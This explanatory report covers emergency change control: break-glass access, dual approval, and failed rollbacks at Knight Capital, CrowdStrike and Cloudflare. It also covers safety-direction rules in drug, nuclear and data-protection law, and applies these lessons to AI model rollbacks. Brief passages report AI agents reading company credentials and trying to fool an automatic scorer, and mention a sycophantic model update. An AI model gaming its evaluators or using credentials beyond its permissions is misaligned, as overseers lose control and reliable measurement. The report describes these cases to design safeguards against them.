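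Hospitals need something similar, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient may not be on the list of people allowed to open that patient's record. The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic records in an emergency. They must also give each user a unique identity and log activity in their systems. The rule lets each hospital decide who may use the emergency procedure and how.

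An organisation first has to define when break-glass access is allowed. NIST's examples, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, are a threat to human life and an event that threatens an organisation's critical work. NIST leaves each organisation to decide the exact conditions and who may act on them. At Google, generally only the engineers responsible for keeping a service running may use break-glass access. A hospital has to give it to far more people, since any doctor on a ward might need it.

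Break-glass access bypasses the permission check, but the person using it still has to prove who they are, because an anonymous override would be very useful to an attacker. Google recommends allowing break-glass access to its internal network only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical locks. Google normally gives no privileges to someone merely for being inside its buildings, so this emergency reliance on location is an exception.

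Break-glass access can range from one command to full control of the system. Full control helps with problems that nobody foresaw, but it also lets a tired engineer make a much larger mistake. For the emergency rollback of a bad change, Barrett and colleagues suggest routing the engineer through a restricted machine that connects only to the relevant servers and has no internet access. The company can then log the session more thoroughly and require a colleague to approve each command.

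Emergency access should also expire on its own, because administrators would often forget to close accounts by hand. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* allows organisations to create emergency accounts without the usual authorisation, then has them remove or disable these accounts automatically after a set time. The FBI's rules for criminal justice data set the limit at 72 hours, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-2(2) Account Management*. A few hours should be enough for a model rollback. The limit applies only to the access, because a rollback that expired with the engineer's permissions would restore the faulty model.

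NIST exempts accounts of last resort, which staff use when the network is down, from automatic removal. This makes sense because an expired account is useless in a disaster. But a permanent account with extensive privileges is also a target for attackers, so a company should keep the account's password or key offline and change it after each use.

Barrett and colleagues want every use of break-glass access to be closely monitored. Each use should immediately send a message to the security team and the engineer's colleagues, so they can help if the emergency is real or cut off the access if somebody has stolen the account. The person using the access should not be able to suppress the message.

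Keeping a useful record is difficult. From a log entry showing that an engineer opened a session with full control, reviewers learn almost nothing about what the engineer did next, and a knowledgeable insider can get around many tools that record typed commands. Barrett and colleagues prefer small, specific functions, which produce specific records. An entry such as "Restored version 7 on all servers" is much easier to check than a record of an hour of typing. They also want engineers to attach an incident or ticket number, because software can check whether the incident exists and whether the action was related to it.

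Google splits the review of break-glass events between two groups. A team might go through recent events at its weekly meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to notice someone repeatedly opening something they don't need. A central security team looks for outside attackers, who may do one slightly odd thing in each of several teams. Barrett and colleagues warn that reviews can become automatic approvals if nobody cares about them.

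### Adding a second person

Multi-party authorisation requires at least one other person to approve an action. It is a middle option between convening an emergency board and letting one engineer act alone. Barrett and colleagues suggest it as a form of break-glass access for unusual actions. It can speed up a response because two people can skip the usual code review and the systems it depends on, though neither can do so alone.

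The delay depends on who can give the second signature. Suppose colleagues on call take ten minutes on average to answer a page, with the exponential reply times used earlier. If the engineer needs a signature from one particular colleague, the wait averages ten minutes and exceeds half an hour 5% of the time. If any of six colleagues can sign, the wait averages 1.7 minutes. A company that wants a second signature in an emergency should therefore accept it from whichever colleague answers first.

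An approval provides little protection if the approver can't refuse the request or doesn't understand it. An engineer may not feel able to reject a request that a manager makes in person. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterward, or having someone independent check a share of all approvals. An older NIST rule quoted by STIG Viewer also requires both people to have enough skill to judge whether a change is correct. Narrow requests also help, because a colleague can assess "restore version 7" in a minute but can't tell what someone will do with an hour of full control.

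Two approvers may also share a weakness. If both use the same type of company computer, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other and approve the request from there. To address this, Google asks the person making a sensitive request to confirm it on a separately secured phone. This doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who would confirm their own request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend requiring both phone confirmation and a second approver.

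NIST calls the arrangement dual authorisation and treats it as optional. CSF Tools' *AC-3* shows that it is in none of NIST's standard sets of controls, even the set for high-impact systems. Under an older version of the text, reproduced in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, organisations were not to require two people when public or environmental safety depended on an immediate response. Under the newer wording in *AC-3 Access Enforcement*, they only have to consider the risk of requiring two people then. The older version was better for emergencies, because a company can now consider the risk and keep the requirement anyway. In some fields, the law lets one person act alone in the safer direction.

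### When exceptional access becomes routine

Break-glass access relies on review after the event, which works only if there are few events. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital's record system. The system gave staff access according to their jobs, and let them override the limits when they needed a record outside their usual patterns.

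In one hospital study, staff used the override so often and so widely that it was no longer an exception. The log was too large for anyone to check for misuse. Staff had to give a reason each time, but many chose a ready-made one or wrote something uninformative. The hospital had a trigger, a record and, nominally, a review, yet nobody could tell from the log which uses were improper.

Reviewing every use of break-glass access quickly becomes impractical as use grows. To take invented numbers, if each review takes five minutes, a team can review ten uses a month in under an hour. Ten thousand uses a month would take 833 hours, which is full-time work for about five people, and reviewers with that workload would soon start approving uses without reading them.

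Much of the override's use may have been ordinary care that the system's designers had failed to foresee, so the study doesn't show that staff were abusing their access. A stricter override could have kept doctors from records they needed. Where staff gave informative reasons, Rostad and Edsberg could use them to work out what normal access should have included. Barrett and colleagues likewise conclude at Google that if a task regularly requires breaking the glass, engineers should build a safe, ordinary way to do it.

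The evidence comes from one record system about twenty years ago, and it concerns people reading records rather than changing anything. AI companies would probably have far fewer emergencies than a hospital. They have the same incentive, though, because an engineer with a deadline will use an override if it is quicker than the official route. In May 2025, someone at xAI bypassed the review process for Grok's prompt when there was no emergency. A company should count its break-glass uses and investigate any increase, even if each use seems reasonable by itself.

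### Facebook's outage in October 2021

An emergency route is useless if it depends on the system that has failed. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance on the network that connects Facebook's data centres, someone issued a command to assess the network's capacity. The command "unintentionally took down all the connections in our backbone network", according to a company post quoted on the mailing list of NANOG (2021), a group of network operators. Facebook had a tool that should have stopped such a command, but the tool had a bug. Communications of the ACM asked the company for details of the tool and got nothing beyond the original post.

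The failure then spread to DNS, the system that translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of servers. Facebook's DNS servers were still running, but they could not reach the data centres, so they stopped advertising their location to the rest of the internet. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* explains that, from outside, it looked as if someone had pulled the cables out of all the data centres at once. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* puts the outage at more than seven hours.

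Facebook's engineers could not use their normal connection to the data centres because the network was down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate relied on DNS, so those had failed too. The out-of-band network, a separate connection meant for this kind of emergency, was also down. The company had to send engineers to the data centres in person, where strict physical security slowed them down. Staff were already authorised to repair the network, so the delay came from getting access to it rather than from waiting for approval.

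A company can look for such dependencies by listing everything an emergency rollback needs, from the pager to the login page to the server that stores the old model, and asking what happens if each one fails. Engineers at AI companies also increasingly depend on the company's own models to diagnose faults, and may be slow without them. A misbehaving agent could interfere with the emergency route too, particularly if it has read the company's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

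Regular tests are the surest way to find these problems, and Barrett and colleagues want the teams that run a service to test its break-glass access themselves. In DORA's survey, only 40% of respondents ran disaster recovery tests, a similar kind of test, at least once a year. A useful test would be to switch off the normal login system and check whether an engineer can still roll back a model.

### An illustration: rolling back a model at night

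This example is invented. Early on a Saturday, version 8 of a chatbot, which is new, begins answering some parents' questions about common children's medicines with ten times the correct dose. It gives about three such answers a minute. A filter for questions about medicines would take hours to write and test, but version 7 is ready to use.

Normally, the heads of product, safety and security must all approve a rollback. The company has not approved rollbacks in advance because they sometimes remove newer safeguards. Its break-glass rule applies when a model's answers could seriously injure people and normal approval would take more than 15 minutes. It allows the engineer on call to restore one of the last two approved versions or take the model offline, but not to load other weights, copy any weights or weaken a filter.

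| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Trigger | An automatic check finds wrong doses and pages the engineer on call |
| 02:18 | Request | The engineer has reproduced the fault in version 8 but not in version 7, and opens an incident |
| 02:19 | Identity check | The engineer uses a physical security key and confirms the request on a separate phone |
| 02:19 | Alert | The system messages the three heads, the security team and six colleagues on call |
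| 02:21 | Second person | The first colleague to answer approves "restore version 7, keep current filters" |
| 02:22 | Limited start | Version 7 takes over 1% of conversations |
| 02:27 | Full rollback | Tests on that 1% look normal, so the engineer extends the rollback to everyone |
| 02:45 | Verification | The engineer asks about doses through each product and finds one partner still using version 8 |
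| 03:05 | Verification | The partner has switched, and the engineer repeats the test |
| 03:10 | Removal of access | The engineer gives up the access, which would have expired at 04:19 |
| Monday | Review | The team and a safety specialist go through the record |

Approval takes three minutes, from 02:18 to 02:21. Without the break-glass rule, the last of the three heads would have answered at 07:40. The extra wait of five hours and 19 minutes would have produced about 960 more wrong doses.

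The instruction says "keep current filters" because the company had tightened a filter on Thursday, after version 7 went out of use. Restoring everything as it was would have corrected the doses but brought back the weakness that the filter change had fixed. The company had tested the new filter with both versions, so the colleague could approve the combination quickly. Without that testing, taking the model offline would have been safer.

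The company also has to plan for a night when nobody answers. If six colleagues each take ten minutes on average to reply, there is about a 5% chance that none of them replies within five minutes. After five minutes without a reply, the engineer may go ahead alone, and the system sends a second, louder alert. The company accepts this because the two permitted actions are hard to misuse. If the login system is down, the engineer can use a key from a sealed safe at the office, which works over a separate network. Opening the safe sets off an alarm.

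At Monday's review, the team compares the log with the incident report and checks that the engineer did nothing beyond the rollback. It also asks why the tests before launch missed the fault, and why the partner's copy was not on the list of places where the model runs. Version 8 stays out of use until engineers repair it and the three heads approve its return in the ordinary way.

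## Emergency changes that made things worse

An emergency board or a break-glass rule can get a change approved within minutes, but the change may still be wrong. At the broker Knight Capital, engineers rolled back a software update and made the fault they were trying to fix worse. The security firm CrowdStrike withdrew a bad update in just over an hour, but that did not repair the computers it had already crashed. At Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, a kill switch took many customers' websites offline.

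### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, traces the fault back nine years. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

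The router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It had to count the shares already traded so that it would stop once the customer's order was filled.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
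3. In 2012, engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag began to arrive. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted.
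6. While this was going on, staff looking for the cause uninstalled the new code from the seven correct servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

The rollback failed because it restored the old code while the system was still receiving the new orders. Power Peg had done no harm for years, presumably because nothing had set the flag. It became dangerous when the new orders set it, although nobody had touched the code since 2005. Before an engineer restores a "last working version", somebody should therefore ask whether its inputs have changed since it last worked.

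The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Over the 45 minutes, the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC does not say when staff removed the new code, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss the rollback caused.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without knowing which server was at fault. But the firm had no procedure for halting it, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The router had also triggered 97 automatic emails about Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

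Requiring more approvals before the router could be disconnected would have made the loss bigger. But a second engineer reviewing the repair might have asked what the old code would do with that day's orders, and disconnecting the router first would have allowed time for that review.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

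### CrowdStrike's fast channel

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs a "sensor" on each customer's computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. The first is to release a new version of it. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on the new version, then releases it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

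CrowdStrike designed the other channel, Rapid Response Content, to keep up with attackers. It delivers files that tell the sensor which suspicious behaviour to look for. The company treated these files as data rather than code. An automatic checker examined each file, but CrowdStrike then sent it out without a staged release.

On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had defined a content type with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. The new file required a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list. Because the sensor runs inside the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows. The automatic checker had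 passed the file because it was also built for 21 values.

CrowdStrike had some reason for confidence, since this type of content had passed a stress test in March and four earlier files had worked. But neither the test nor those files had required the sensor to read the missing value, so they provided no evidence about the part that failed.

CrowdStrike released the file "as part of regular operations", not as an emergency change, to gather data on possible new attack techniques. A channel built for urgent threats had become the ordinary route for this kind of content, so even files that could wait skipped the staged release. An AI company with a fast route for editing system prompts could easily start using it for routine changes too. It could prevent this by making staff explain why a change cannot wait.

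CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after that were safe, but those that had already crashed did not recover by themselves. CrowdStrike does not say why, but according to its reports, the sensor saves these files to disk and its driver loads early when Windows starts. A crashed computer would therefore probably have loaded the bad file again and crashed before it could download a good one.

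Customers and partners restored many systems within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of sensors were back online. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was practically complete.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike began sending each new file to a small group first and then to progressively larger ones, pausing at each stage to look for problems. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these files.

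### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and screens requests for attacks. In the first week of December 2025, a critical weakness in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, became public. Cloudflare's firewall could examine only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, and engineers started raising this limit to one megabyte to protect more of the customers who used React. According to Cloudflare (2025), they released the change gradually and noticed during the release that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers, so they switched it off.

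They did this through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the software run another set of rules and record the result. The kill switch correctly made the servers skip the rule, but a later line of code still tried to read the result. Because there was no result, the code failed, and visitors to the affected websites got error messages.

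The error had been in the code for years. Engineers had used the kill switch successfully in earlier incidents, and this time they followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to an "execute" rule.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and reached the whole network within a minute. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts and reversed the change at 09:11. Service was back to normal at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Cloudflare says staff identified the problem quickly, but it does not explain what happened in the 21 minutes between declaring the incident and reversing the change.

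The larger limit was the urgent change, and engineers released it carefully. Switching off the tool protected nobody and could have waited, but it took effect everywhere at once because of the system that happened to control it.

Cloudflare already knew this system was dangerous. On 18 November, a faulty update to its bot detector had spread across the network and disrupted it for about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The company had planned to roll out such changes gradually but had not finished the work. After the December outage, it froze changes to the network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them.

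By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool that releases most settings changes in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses bad changes. Teams can use it for settings like the one that caused the December outage. The company also changed its emergency "break-glass" access, which had covered only a handful of people and a limited set of tools. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a large outage could have locked its engineers out, as happened at Facebook in 2021. It set up backup login routes for 18 important services and tested them in a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April.

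Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible but hard to test. The work also caused another outage on 20 February, when new automation meant to replace a risky manual process failed (Cloudflare, 2026). Safety improvements therefore need the same staged release as any other change.

### Urgent patches at the NSA

A series of technology failures hit US companies and agencies in November 2026. An official has linked only one of them, at the National Security Agency (NSA), to urgent security patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had helped to find widespread weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that this led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after the patching some systems did "not come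 back up" as expected. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's classified internal network was disrupted for three days.

The NSA said the trouble arose during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, because staff can install an urgent patch during scheduled maintenance. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who agree with Clayton about the cause. But Clayton did not say that anyone had hurried or skipped a test, so the case is only weak evidence that haste is dangerous.

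### Rehearsing the rollback

An emergency leaves little time for testing, but engineers can test a rollback long before they need it. If Knight had sent flagged orders to a test copy of the old code, it would have seen Power Peg start up. Cloudflare could have tried its kill switch on each type of rule. Such tests have to use current inputs and cover each kind of action separately.

It also has to cover more than the most recent change. A Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 came from a fault that had been in the system since July, and Microsoft does not attribute it to hurried patching. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an executive who said that the usual rollback tools could not "quickly revert the change" because it was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour.

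Microsoft's automatic response helped spread the failure. When servers became unavailable, the service redirected their traffic to other servers with the same fault (Microsoft, 2026). Within two hours, the failure peaked with more than 80% of servers unresponsive. Servers that came back online failed again under the backlog of traffic.

The NSA seems to have faced a milder version of this problem. In *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), a source said on the second day of the outage that the network was working but staff were still arriving in shifts because logging in put the most strain on it. A rehearsal should therefore include the return of users, and a company should have a way to let them back gradually.

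### When a small first release is worth the wait

Releasing a fix to a small share of users first limits the damage if the fix is bad, but the original fault continues for everyone else in the meantime. Suppose the original fault does d units of damage per minute, and the trial lasts t minutes. Let q be the chance that the fix is harmful, c the chance that the trial reveals this, and H the extra damage if a harmful fix reaches everyone. The trial is worthwhile, roughly, if:

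q × c × H > d × t

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one fix in ten is harmful and the trial reveals four-fifths of the harmful ones. If a bad fix would, for 25 minutes, add ten times as much damage per minute as the original fault, a trial of up to about 20 minutes is worthwhile. If a bad fix would only double the damage per minute, the limit is about two minutes.

At Cloudflare, the testing tool was doing no damage, so d was zero and a trial of any length would have made sense. In the example of the children's medicine chatbot, the five-minute trial of version 7 allowed about 15 more wrong doses. With the same values for q and c, that trial was justified only if a bad rollback would have done at least as much harm as about 190 wrong doses.

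A complete shutdown usually doesn't need a trial, because its effect on the service is easy to predict. Switching off one part is riskier, since other parts may depend on it.

The trial also has to test the part of the system that the fix changes. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the programme that needed the code had not yet begun, so the staging did not show how the code would behave in use.

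### Automatic checks and a way back

An automatic health check compares measurements such as the error rate before and after a change. If Cloudflare's alerts had triggered an automatic reversal, the December outage could have ended at about 08:51 instead of 09:12. Automatic reversal is safe only if the earlier state still works, which is why the rehearsal matters. At Knight, automatically returning to the old code would have caused the same disaster, but automatically disconnecting the router at the $2 million limit would have prevented most of it.

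Engineers also need a way to undo the fix that does not depend on anything the fix might break. CrowdStrike could send out a corrected file, but a computer that crashed during startup probably could not receive it. A safer design for changing software on customers' machines would keep the previous file on the machine and restore it after a failed start.

### What carries over to AI models

Rehearsing rollbacks and keeping a way to undo the fix also work well for a model that runs on the company's own servers. If it has permission to use the requests, an AI company could regularly run its previous model on a sample of recent requests to check whether that model still works with the current prompt, filters and tools. But undoing a fix cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent or reverse what a user has already done on the model's advice.

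Health checks work less well for AI models than for ordinary software, because a model can give a harmful answer quickly and fluently without causing a software error. GPT-4o's sycophantic update looked good in a trial with users. A useful health check for a model has to examine its answers. Before an emergency, the company could prepare ordinary tasks with known answers and dangerous requests that the model should refuse. During the emergency, engineers would add the questions that exposed the fault. They should make sure the model can't access the checker, since OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer in July 2026.

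Releasing a fix to a small share of users first reveals common faults quickly but can miss rare ones. Suppose a model has a million conversations an hour and the company gives a new version 1% of them, or 10,000 an hour. If the fix breaks half of all conversations, engineers will know within seconds. If it causes a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 conversations, or three hours, for a 95% chance that the fault appears even once, and somebody still has to notice it. This is a reason to return to a model that has been in use for weeks rather than write a new patch, as long as the old model works with the current prompt and tools.

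An AI company should be more careful about copying what Cloudflare does when a component fails. If Cloudflare's bot detector now receives data it cannot read, it keeps using the old data, or lets traffic through if it has none. That is sensible because a few more bots do less harm than an outage. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon should block requests instead. The kill switch for such a filter also needs testing. If engineers turn the filter off, other code that finds no danger score could treat every request as safe, and the service would appear to be working normally.

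## Fields whose rules depend on the direction of change

An engineer who decides in advance whether a broken filter should block requests or let them through is judging which mistake would be worse. US and European laws on medicines, nuclear power and data protection reflect a similar judgment. They let one party act at once to protect the public but require wider agreement to reduce that protection. Some blockchain systems have similar rules, and one that lacked them lost tens of millions of dollars in 2021 during the wait for a vote.

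### Stronger warnings on medicines

In the US, a drug's maker normally needs consent from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to rewrite the drug's label. But under the regulation on changes to approved drugs, eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, how long the maker must wait before making a change depends partly on whether the change makes the drug safer.

| Change | When the maker may go ahead |
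|---|---|
| Strengthen a warning because of new evidence | As soon as the FDA receives the application |
| Weaken or remove a warning | After the FDA approves |
| Add a quality test in the factory | As soon as the FDA receives the application |
| Drop a quality test to match an official standard | 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless it objects |
| Correct an editorial slip in the label | At once, with a note in the next annual report |

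The FDA calls the immediate route "changes being effected". Besides warnings, it covers stronger statements about overdose or dependence, and dosage instructions that make the drug safer to use. It also lets a maker delete a false or unsupported claim about what the drug can treat. A deletion can count as protective because the test is how the change affects patients.

The main safeguard is the standard of evidence. The maker must have newly acquired information, and to add a warning it must also have enough evidence that the drug causes the harm. The FDA (2008) wrote both conditions into the rules for drugs and into similar rules for biological products and medical devices. The conditions help prevent badly founded warnings, which can frighten patients away from a treatment they need. The FDA also reviews the change afterwards and can reject it.

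A maker may not want to use this power, since a stronger warning can reduce sales and help people who sue over earlier injuries. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine, and a clinician injected Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, directly into her arm. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a slower drip instead. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate.

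Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the jury and the FDA, which had approved the existing label. Six of the nine justices disagreed. The Court held that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning first and sought approval afterwards, and that it had no clear evidence that the FDA would have refused. Such a change had to be based on new information, but a new analysis of old reports could qualify, and Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections.

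The three dissenting justices thought the FDA had already weighed the risks of this kind of injection against its benefits. They did not want juries to redo that calculation, because a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the drug helped. They were right that a more cautious label is not always safer. But the majority's rule is useful because a company that can strengthen a warning on its own can't easily blame its regulator for its own delay, which makes that power close to a duty.

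Makers of generic drugs do not have this power. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that they cannot strengthen a warning by themselves, because generic drugs must carry the same label as the original brand. The FDA (2013) proposed to let them use the immediate route, but the regulation still did not include the proposed paragraph in August 2026. Even brand-name makers need prior approval to change the Highlights, the summary at the top of the label, so a doctor who reads only the summary could miss a warning that the maker has already added further down.

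### Approving a class of changes in advance

The drug regulation also has a way to shorten the wait that does not depend on the direction of change. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a protocol for a type of manufacturing change that sets out the tests the maker will run and the results it must get. If the FDA approves it, later changes of that type may need less review, because following the protocol reduces the risk.

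Congress extended this idea to medical devices in December 2022, when it allowed the FDA to approve "predetermined change control plans". Under the FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, from December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device and can then make the changes without a new one, as long as it follows the plan.

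Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Hospitals keep buying new scanners, and the company wants to retrain the software on images from them. Its plan could allow this retraining but not a new use, such as finding tumours. It could also require each new version to find at least as many strokes as the original in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. The company could release a version the same week it passed, and would hold back any that failed.

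This approach can speed up changes that widen what a device does, which the labelling rule for drugs would not allow. The regulator accepts this because it has already seen the limits and the tests. But like changes an IT board approves in advance, the plan covers only what somebody foresaw, so repairing an unexpected fault may fall outside it unless the plan includes a return to the previous version.

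Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. Suppose a retrained version that is no better than required has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plan should therefore limit how often the company can reuse the same test scans, or require fresh ones.

### Breaking a nuclear licence to protect the public

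A US nuclear plant must operate within its licence, which includes technical specifications. These limit things like temperature and pressure, and list the equipment that must be working. Obeying them could be dangerous in an emergency if, for example, staff need water from a tank that the specifications require them to keep full.

Since 1983, 10 CFR 50.54(x) has let the staff of a US nuclear plant depart from its licence in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious action within the licence that would protect the public equally well. The eCFR also contains a version of the rule for newer types of reactor, with the same conditions.

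The companion rule, 50.54(y), requires one licensed senior operator to approve the departure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest-ranking person who may give approval. Senior operators have passed an NRC examination, and an operating plant must always have one on site, so approval doesn't have to wait for someone off site. The plant must tell the NRC about the departure within an hour.

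An incident in Japan shows why the approver should be at the plant. On the evening of 12 March 2011, workers at Fukushima Daiichi were pumping seawater into a damaged reactor to cool it. An executive of the plant's owner telephoned from the prime minister's office and told the site manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop because officials there were still discussing the pumping. Yoshida quietly told his staff to carry on, then announced over the company's video link that the pumping would stop. The cooling continued only because he deceived his superiors. Under the American rule, it is at least clear that someone at the plant can approve an emergency departure from the licence.

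An operator who sees danger can shut a reactor down in seconds, but before restarting it, the staff must check that the plant meets the conditions in its licence. If it does, the company can usually restart the reactor without asking the NRC, although the NRC may require its approval after a serious incident. If the plant does not meet the conditions, a senior operator cannot waive them just because the company wants to sell electricity again.

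For that, the company has to ask the NRC not to enforce the condition. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, such a notice can also keep a plant running when it would otherwise have to shut down with no benefit to health or safety. An unnecessary shutdown strains the equipment, but the company also loses money whenever its reactor is off, so it has a reason to exaggerate the strain. Having the NRC decide is a sensible check on that incentive.

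The nuclear rule defines the protective direction by the purpose of an action rather than its type. An operator may have to open a valve that the licence requires to stay shut, or bypass a safety device that is making things worse. The rule can therefore cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement under stress. An operator could be wrong about the danger or miss a safer option within the licence. Because the rule requires only that no equivalent lawful action be "immediately apparent", an operator is not at fault for missing an option that takes an hour to work out, which is fair to the operator but does not make the mistake less dangerous.

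### Three months to persuade the other regulators

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, that is Ireland. The other national authorities can comment on or object to the Irish authority's draft decisions. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, decides by a two-thirds majority.

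Article 66 lets a single authority skip this process when people's rights need urgent protection. The authority's measures apply only in its own country and last at most three months, and it must promptly explain them to the other authorities. It can then ask the Board for a final decision. The Board decides urgent cases within two weeks by a simple majority, so the later review also requires fewer votes than usual.

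Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used this power against Meta. The EDPB had found in December 2022 that Meta could not use its contract with users to justify tracking them for advertising (EDPB, 2023). The Irish authority had ordered Meta to comply, but Meta did not show that it had. On 14 July 2023, Norway banned Meta from tracking Norwegians for advertising on the basis of a contract or the company's "legitimate interest". It also fined Meta one million crowns (about $90,000) a day, according to Rappler.

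On 26 September, Norway asked the Board to extend the measures to the whole European Economic Area. The Board agreed on 27 October, and Ireland imposed the wider ban on 10 November, almost four months after Norway had acted alone. The Board also counted it against Ireland that it had not answered a request for help from Norway in time. Under the GDPR, such a failure creates a presumption that the matter is urgent, which makes it easier for other authorities to act without the slow one.

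Meta objected that it was about to let users choose between consenting and paying for a subscription, and that the Board had ignored weeks of discussion about this plan. But Meta had been given since December to comply, so waiting for another promise would have rewarded it for delay.

The Board does not always support the authority that acted first. In 2021, Hamburg's authority made an emergency order to stop Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. On 7 June it asked for a permanent measure across the EU, but the Board found too little evidence, according to JD Supra. The Board told the Irish authority to investigate instead. The safeguard worked as intended, because Hamburg could impose a short local restriction on its own judgement but needed better evidence to make it permanent.

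The National Law Review reports that in February 2026 the EU's highest court confirmed that companies can also challenge the Board's binding decisions directly, not just the national decisions that follow.

A short time limit can run out before the slower process finishes. Norway's ban took effect in early August, so it ended about a week before the Irish decision. New procedural rules, published by the Council of the EU, address this by requiring an authority to ask for the Board's decision at least four weeks before its measures expire. If the Board orders final measures, the responsible authority must adopt them before that expiry date. The Board's chair has a week to register a complete request, so if the chair uses the full week and the Board takes two weeks to decide, one week remains to put the result into effect. This leaves little time for the Board to ask for more documents, so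 a careful authority would apply earlier. The new rules apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

### A seven-day wait to stop the payments

Compound is a lending service that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its token, COMP, or their chosen representatives must vote on each change to the program, and an approved change takes effect only after two days. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the founders wanted to stop anyone from quickly forcing through malicious code and to give up their own control.

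Proposal 62, which took effect on 29 September 2021, was meant to adjust how the program rewarded users with COMP, but an error let some of them claim far too much. The proposal had passed by 729,781 votes to nil, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), and neither the vote nor the waiting period had exposed the error.

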